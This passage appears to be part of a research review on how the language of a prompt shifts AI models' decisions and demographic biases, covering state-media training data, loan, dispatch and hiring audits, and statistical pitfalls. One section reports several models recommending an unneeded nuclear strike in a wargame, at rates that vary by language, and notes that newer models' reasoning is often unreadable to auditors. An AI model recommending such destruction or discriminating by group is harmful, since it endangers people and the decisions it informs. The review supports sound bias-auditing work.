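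The proposed explanation is that governments that control the media also shape the text models learn from. In a public collection of web pages used for training, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with articles the state had scripted or promoted. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. When the researchers trained a small open model, Llama 2 13B, on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its Chinese answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

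Training on ordinary Chinese web pages also made that model's answers more favourable, though less so. State media therefore probably explain part of the difference between the languages, and other Chinese text explains some of the rest. The comparison of 37 countries shows only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text the commercial models were trained on.

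The pattern also appears in models newer than GPT-3.5. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by the same researchers, describes similar results from GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Messing, one of the researchers, gives a correlation of −0.89 for current models between a country's press freedom and how much more favourable the answers are in its own language than in English. All the current models they tested were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

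### The language of the reasoning

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning.

The scenario is a board game between two invented countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. The model advises that country and chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear strike. A strike always wins the game, and the other side can't retaliate. In the version Touchent used for this test, the country is already winning and has no need to strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in the following shares of 30 runs each:

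| Prompt language | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Changing the reasoning language lowered the rate of strike recommendations by 65 percentage points on average, and changing the prompt language lowered it by 22. A poor translation of the scenario can't explain the fall from 93% to 37%, because both groups of runs used the same English text. Touchent concludes that the reasoning language drives the effect. It clearly matters most, but the prompt language probably has some effect too. With Japanese reasoning, the model recommended a strike in 11 of 30 runs after an English prompt and 2 of 30 after a Japanese one (p ≈ 0.01).

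When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned the moral consequences of a strike or the lives it would take, although the prompt included neither. In English, it mentioned them less often, and when it did, it rarely recommended a strike. This fits the idea that people writing about nuclear weapons in Japanese focus more on the victims. However, the model produced its reasoning and recommendation together, so the reasoning may not have caused the recommendation.

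The instruction about reasoning also raised the share of English runs in which the model recommended a strike from 40% to 93%. Without the instruction, the model recommended a strike in none of the Japanese runs. An auditor who adds such an instruction to control the language is therefore not testing the model as people normally use it.

Prompting in Japanese did not make every model more cautious. GPT-5.2 recommended a strike in at least 93% of runs in every language and scenario. In the scenario where the country was already winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended one in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in French and Portuguese. Testing Gemini only in English and Japanese would have missed the higher rate in French.

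Touchent did not test GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Neither model produces hidden reasoning before replying, so an auditor could read any reasoning in the reply, whereas the reasoning of newer models is often impossible to read.

### Where English helped and where it did not

The table leaves out the strike recommendations, because a strike that favours one country destroys the other.

| Study | English more favourable | English less favourable | Little or no difference |
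|---|---|---|---|
| Huijzer and Chen | | GPT-3.5: approval 26 to 29 points less likely than in Dutch | GPT-4o: about 2 points more likely than in Dutch |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo: universities in English-speaking countries | All three models: universities in most other countries | GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet: universities in English-speaking countries, on average |
| Cedro and colleagues | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet: higher payment than in Chinese | The other 16 comparisons: lower payment | |
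| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o: fewer "bad" labels than in Finnish; Qwen-7B: higher ratings than in Chinese | GPT-4o: fewer "good" labels than in Chinese; Qwen-7B: lower ratings than in Finnish | |
| Waight and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o: governments of countries with the freest press, slightly | All four models: the Chinese government; governments of most countries with little press freedom | Governments of the United Kingdom and the United States |

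These results support the claim that prompt language can change a decision, sometimes by a lot, but not a general rule that English prompts bring better decisions. The only study that had GPT-3.5 approve or refuse requests from people found a large difference in favour of Dutch. Only Liu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4, and they measured its scores for places, not its decisions about people.

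Most consistently, universities and governments that control the press tend to do better when the prompt is in their own country's language. An auditor who asks only about American universities could therefore conclude that English has an advantage, while asking only about Chinese ones could lead her to the opposite conclusion. She can avoid this by choosing cases from the countries of all the languages she compares, or cases with no link to any country.

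A claim about decisions should also specify the model, the other language and the kind of decision, because a result for GPT-4o may not hold for GPT-3.5.

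## How gender and race gaps change with the language

To find out whether a gender or race gap depends on the language, an auditor has to measure the gap in each language and subtract one from the other. Comparing overall approval rates isn't enough, because a model may approve more loans in English but treat women and men alike in every language, or have the same approval rate in every language but treat women worse in one of them.

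### Subtracting one gap from another

The formula is:

difference between gaps = gap in English − gap in the other language

In this invented example, two models score job applicants out of 100, with men as the reference group:

| Model | Prompt language | Women | Men | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | 82 | 80 | 81 | +2 |
| A | Turkish | 72 | 70 | 71 | +2 |
| B | English | 76 | 76 | 76 | 0 |
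| B | Turkish | 71 | 81 | 76 | −10 |

Model A gives everyone 10 points more in English, but women are 2 points ahead in both languages, so the difference between gaps is 2 − 2 = 0. Model B has the same average in both languages, but the difference between its gaps is 0 − (−10) = 10 points. An auditor who compared only the averages would worry about model A and miss that model B's gap changes with the language.

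With yes/no decisions, a higher approval rate in one language can distort comparisons of gaps between languages. Suppose women's log-odds of approval are 0.41 higher than men's in both languages, and the model approves 50% of men in English but 90% in Dutch. It then approves 60% of women in English and 93% in Dutch. The gap is 10 percentage points in English and only 3 in Dutch because there is less room above 90%. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) measured gaps in log-odds for this reason.

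The difference between two gaps is also less certain than either gap alone. If the auditor collects separate data in each language:

standard error of the difference = √(standard error in English² + standard error in the other language²)

If the gaps in two languages are estimated independently and with equal precision, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.4 times the standard error of each gap. A gap can therefore be statistically significant in one language but not the other even when there is little evidence that the two gaps differ.

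### Favoured groups in English and Dutch

Huijzer and Chen took their 70 requests from Tamkin and colleagues, who had used a language model to write them. In each request, a yes benefits the person concerned. Tamkin and colleagues had tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in English and found that it favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured older people.

For the Dutch comparison, Huijzer and Chen varied the person's age (25, 45 or 65), gender and background (Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, European-American, African-American or Mexican). They described each combination once with an explicit label and four times with different names. They also used two languages and six versions of the instructions, one standard and five meant to reduce bias:

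70 × 3 × 2 × 6 × 5 × 2 × 6 = 151,200 prompts

The table gives the gaps, in log-odds, with the standard instructions. A positive figure means the model was more likely to say yes to the first group.

| Groups compared | Signal | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, Dutch | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Label | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| | Name | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
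| African-American and European-American | Label | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| | Name | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Turkish and European-American | Label | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| | Name | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

Both models favoured women and African-Americans in both languages, and generally favoured 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds. With labels, GPT-3.5's gap in favour of African-Americans more than doubled in Dutch, from 0.16 to 0.38. For a request with an even chance of approval, a gap of 0.16 would raise the probability of a yes to 54%, and a gap of 0.38 would raise it to 59%. With names, the gap was the same in both languages.

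GPT-3.5's gender gap was larger in Dutch with either signal, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Huijzer and Chen report a separate regression for each language but no test of the difference between languages, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

These gaps changed far less than GPT-3.5's overall approval rate, which was 26 to 29 points higher in Dutch. GPT-4o's overall rate was almost the same in both languages, but its gap for African-Americans varied.

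With GPT-4o and labels, African-Americans were 3.7 percentage points ahead of European-Americans in Dutch and 2.5 points ahead in English over all 70 requests. Some of the percentages in the paper make the Dutch gaps look much larger because they leave out requests where the answer was nearly certain. In this comparison, that left 10 requests in Dutch and 18 in English, with gaps of 19.5 and 7.6 points.

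The paper's percentages for gender are even less reliable. They give each gender's difference from the average of both, so the figures for men and women should add up to zero, but they don't. In the table covering all 70 requests, men come out ahead with GPT-3.5, contrary to the regression.

Prompting GPT-4o in Dutch did not help people with a Dutch background. Their approval rate was about average in English and 1.2 to 1.5 points below average in Dutch. The home advantage Liu and colleagues found for universities did not extend to people in this test.

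The most effective of the five extra instructions told the model to ignore demographics, take the role of an unbiased expert and follow a set of reasoning steps. On average, it reduced the difference between the most and least favoured groups by about 27%. In English, all five instructions reduced the gaps with GPT-4o, but not all of them did with GPT-3.5.

The two models showed almost no bias when they summarised the same requests. Huijzer and Chen removed the demographic words from the summaries and had the models make the yes/no decision again from the remaining text. Across both languages, the only group that differed significantly from the reference group was 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries, with names as the signal. This may be a chance result, given the number of comparisons.

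### Emergency calls in English and Mandarin

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2. The models read transcripts of invented emergency calls and chose one of five priorities, from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response).

The researchers wrote 15 calls, five each for race, gender and religious appearance, and made two versions of each. For race, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or did not mention race. For gender, the victim, caller or suspect was either a woman or a man. An interpreter wrote the Mandarin versions and set them in Chinese locations. Each model judged every version 30 times, for a total of 19,800 replies.

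| Signal | Average size of gap, English | Average size of gap, Mandarin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | +0.054 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | −0.075 |
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | +0.034 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 | +0.005 |

The gaps are measured in priority levels, so a gap of 0.1 equals moving one call in ten up or down by one level. The race gap was about twice as large in English, and the gender gap was about twice as large in Mandarin. These differences almost cancel out in the combined figures, so an auditor who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the language made no difference.

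Guey and colleagues ignored the direction of each gap when they calculated these averages. A gap of +0.3 in English and one of −0.3 in Mandarin would count as equal, even though the model favours opposite groups. In three of the 15 calls, the average gap pointed in opposite directions in the two languages.

In the results for single calls, the models tended to assign a higher priority when the victim was a woman, and more so in Mandarin than in English. For someone followed home at night, the increase was 0.27 levels in English and 0.37 in Mandarin. For a neighbour with bruises, it was 0.09 in English and 0.20 in Mandarin.

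Race had a measurable effect in only two calls. When the caller had been followed home, describing the man as Black lowered the priority by 0.22 levels in English and 0.11 in Mandarin. When a drunk man was harassing people outside a bar, the same description raised it by 0.12 in English (p = 0.002) and 0.06 in Mandarin, where the result is not significant (p = 0.11). But those p-values imply that the English and Mandarin gaps differ by only about one standard error in the bar call, which is well within chance. They differ by about 1.2 standard errors in the other call. The evidence that race matters more in English is therefore weaker than the doubling of the average effect suggests.

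The setting may also have contributed, because the Mandarin versions changed the city as well as the language. A caller who describes a suspect as Black narrows the search more in a Chinese city than in most American cities.

In both languages, the gaps were mostly in ambiguous calls. They averaged 0.21 priority levels for calls about matters such as loitering or an abandoned bag, and 0.02 for violence in progress, which the models almost always gave the same priority. A higher priority brings help to the caller sooner, but it also sends armed officers more urgently after the person described.

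### Gendered descriptions in six languages

*Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares gender bias in GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 Turbo model behind ChatGPT across English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It does not test race.

In one test, the models chose ten words from a list to describe a man or woman with a given name, age and occupation. For each type of word, the researchers calculated:

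ratio = how often the model chose it for women / how often it chose it for men

In nearly all the languages, both models chose words about caring for others more often for women and words about outstanding ability more often for men. For some kinds of words, the gaps were smallest in Japanese.

In another test, the models wrote two lines of dialogue between two women, two men, or a woman and a man. The table shows how many of GPT-4's 100 dialogues for each pair of speakers were on each of three topics.

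| Topic | Speakers | English | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Two women | 9% | 9% | 8% | 48% | 51% | 41% |
| | Two men | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Career | Two women | 43% | 22% | 25% | 22% | 21% | 12% |
| | Two men | 58% | 33% | 38% | 58% | 48% | 16% |
| Complaints | Woman speaks first to a man | 39% | 16% | 32% | 51% | 6% | 9% |
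| | Man speaks first to a woman | 7% | 0% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

For appearance, the gap between women and men was 9 points in English and 46 in Chinese. The 37-point difference is more than six standard errors, so chance does not explain it. For complaints, the gap was 32 points in English and 4 in Japanese. The language in which GPT-4 was more stereotyped therefore depended on the stereotype. The one about women and appearance was much stronger in the three Asian languages than in English, while the one about women complaining to men was stronger in English than in Japanese or Korean.

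ChatGPT sorted the dialogues into topics and GPT-4 checked the results, so some of the differences may come from how those models classify text in each language. But classification errors could produce the appearance gap only if they affected women's dialogues far more than men's.

### GPT-4 on direct questions and word associations

Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 two tests in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. The first asked 100 questions on each of five subjects, including gender and race, taken from the American set that Neplenbroek and colleagues had adapted for *MBBQ*. The second was the word-matching test from Bai's team. They translated both tests with DeepL.

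The right answer to some of the questions is "unknown" because they don't contain enough information. On the questions of this kind about gender, the bias score was 0.22 in Arabic and 0.16 in Chinese and French, where 0 means no preference for the stereotype. Averaged over subjects, scores on the questions were low in English and Chinese and high in Arabic and Spanish. But in the word-matching test, English had some of the highest scores and French some of the lowest, so the ranking of the languages depended on whether the test asked about a stereotype directly.

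Other questions do contain the answer. For these, the score is:

bias score = 2 × (answers that match the stereotype / answers that name a group) − 1

These bias scores are flawed because they depend partly on how often the correct answer matches the stereotype. GPT-4 answered more than 90% of the nationality questions correctly in every language, yet most languages had a bias score of at least 0.5, which means that at least 75% of the answers matched the stereotype. This is possible only if the correct answer matched the stereotype in about two thirds of the questions, so a model that answered everything correctly would have a bias score of about 0.3. Liang and Mahmoud used the first 100 questions for each subject, which were apparently not balanced, so the high gender scores (0.53 in English and 0.60 in Arabic) may have the same cause.

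### Bias scores that do not measure a gap

A model can get a worse bias score in one language without treating groups more unequally. *Mind the Language Gap* (Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o, in English, Spanish, French, German, Catalan and Luxembourgish. Each of its several hundred prompts, which covered seven kinds of prejudice, had an expected unbiased answer. On average, the models gave that answer most often in English and least often in Luxembourgish.

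Buscemi and colleagues conclude that the models are more biased in languages with less training text. But a model that misunderstands a question in Luxembourgish also fails the test, even if it favors neither group. Unlike Neplenbroek and colleagues, Buscemi and colleagues used no control questions to distinguish bias from misunderstanding.

Another weakness is that the researchers discarded answers their software could not read. In 14% of the combinations of language and subject, they discarded more than a tenth of the answers. Most of the discarded answers came from prompts about sexism and racism. GPT-4o also translated all the prompts, which may have helped it answer them. Its Catalan result was the second best of any model in any language, so models did not always do worse in languages with little training text.

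Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, avoided translated prompts by collecting 12,000 Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German. Six models, including GPT-4o, chose between a stereotyped version of each post and one with the groups reversed. Each model chose ten times per post, and if x is the number of times it chose the stereotyped version, then:

score = 2 × |x − 5| / 10

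A score of 0 means five choices each way, and a score of 1 means ten identical choices. A model therefore scores 1 whether it always accepts the stereotype or always rejects it. As Sun acknowledges, this measures how consistently the models chose, not which group they favoured. Averaged across the models, gender scores were highest in Spanish and race scores were highest in German, while English had the lowest scores for both.

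Choosing by coin toss would give an average score of 0.246, because ten tosses seldom split five to five. GPT-4o's scores for gender and race were below this in all four languages, ranging from 0.18 to 0.24. This may be because it habitually picked the first option, which would give a score of 0 if each version came first five times. Its low scores are therefore not good evidence that it lacked stereotypes.

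### Messages to men and women in 16 languages

Pauli and colleagues tested whether the recipient's gender changes a persuasive message. They prompted models to write messages to, for example, persuade a "female coworker" or a "male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. They then used GPT-4o to compare each pair of messages on 19 qualities.

In English, all 13 models wrote warmer, more emotional and more polite messages to women, and more direct and practical ones to men. In an invitation to learn a language together, Llama 3.3 wrote about quality time to a sister and about careers and travel to a brother. Human raters who compared Llama's messages found the same overall pattern, though they often disagreed about individual pairs of messages.

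The researchers had GPT-5 mini write in 16 languages while keeping the prompt in English. The differences were mostly in the same direction in every language. Their total size was significantly larger in Chinese than in any other language except English, so the gap in English was not unusually small.

The researchers compared the results for 15 of the languages with a United Nations index of gender inequality for the country where most of each language's speakers live, and found no correlation. But they tested only one model, and the English prompt may have influenced how it represented the recipient.

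GPT-4o's own language bias could also affect the comparison. When the researchers translated the messages into English and scored them again, the total gap usually changed by less than 15%, but in Vietnamese it changed by about half.

### Equal treatment or local opinion

All these studies treat a gap of zero as the ideal. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models with people in the countries where each language is spoken.

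Choi and colleagues prompted six models to act as a hiring manager who had just hired someone. The prompt specified only the person's sex, and each model rated the person on 100 statements from a personality questionnaire. The study focused on emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence on others and sentimentality. The researchers ran the questionnaire 400 times for each combination of model, language and sex, which produced 1.92 million ratings.

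The human baselines come from an earlier study in which people in 48 countries described themselves on the same questionnaire. The table shows the standardised difference between women and men, and positive figures mean higher emotionality for women.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
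| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro (for the Japanese market) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X (South Korea) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| People | 0.98 (United States) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |

Claude's gap in Korean was the largest, about five times the difference that Koreans report about themselves. The three Asian models had much smaller gaps, mostly below the human baseline.

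Which language GPT-5.2 did worst in depends on the standard. If men and women should get equal ratings, it did worst in English, with a gap of 1.76. If its gap should match the local one, it did best in English, at 1.8 times the American gap, and worst in Japanese, at 3.1 times the Japanese gap. The ranking also depends on whether the two gaps are compared by ratio or by difference. The ratio is higher in Korean than in English (2.3 and 1.8), but the difference is smaller (0.52 and 0.78).

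The human figures are also an imperfect standard because, as Choi and colleagues point out, people described themselves, while the models rated a stranger. The standardised differences are not fully comparable either. For people, the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another, but for a model it measures how much its ratings of the same imaginary person vary. A model with uniform ratings can therefore have a very large standardised difference even if its average ratings of men and women are close.

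Matching the local average may not be desirable, because an employer in Seoul needs to know about the woman she has hired rather than Korean women in general. The human baseline is more useful for judging whether a model exaggerates a real average difference than for deciding how the model should treat an individual.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of these studies translated their tests, while Sun used local posts, which differ in subject and tone as well as language. In Sun's data, the average score was 0.069 higher in German than in English. But it was also 0.059 higher for Australian posts than for Canadian ones, although both sets were in English. Differences between communities could therefore explain much of the apparent effect of language. An auditor could separate the effects of community and language by translating each set of local texts into the other language and testing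 all four versions.

The effect of language also depends on how the prompt signals identity. GPT-3.5 favoured African-Americans much more in Dutch than in English when Huijzer and Chen used labels, but not when they used names. Dutch, American and Turkish names may not signal a background equally clearly in both languages, so the auditor should repeat the manipulation check in each. For GPT-4, the ranking of the languages also differed between direct questions and word associations.

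The studies also measured different outcomes: loan approvals, police priorities, conversation topics and personality ratings. These need not change in the same way when the language changes. Most of the studies used different models, and Choi and colleagues found that the direction of the change depended on the model. Claude's gap was larger in Korean than in English, while GPT-5.2's was smaller.

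### What an English-only audit misses

English-only hiring audits usually compare groups relevant to the United States. In the Netherlands, an audit also needs to cover people of Turkish and Moroccan background. GPT-3.5 favoured African-Americans but marked down people labelled as Turkish, in English as well as Dutch. An auditor who tested only the American groups could wrongly conclude that the model favours minorities in general.

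An English-only audit can also miss a stereotype that is weak in English but strong in another language. GPT-4 rarely made women talk about their appearance in English dialogues, but did so in nearly half of its Chinese dialogues. Testing only in English can overestimate a gap too. GPT-5.2's personality ratings showed a larger gender gap in English than in Korean.

Testing whether a gap changes with the language takes more answers than repeating the English audit in a second language. With approval rates near 50%, an auditor who needs 2,000 independent answers in total to detect a gap of 6 percentage points in one language needs about 8,000 across both languages to detect a 6-point difference between their gaps. If she can't collect that many, she can still report the gap in each language with its margin of error.
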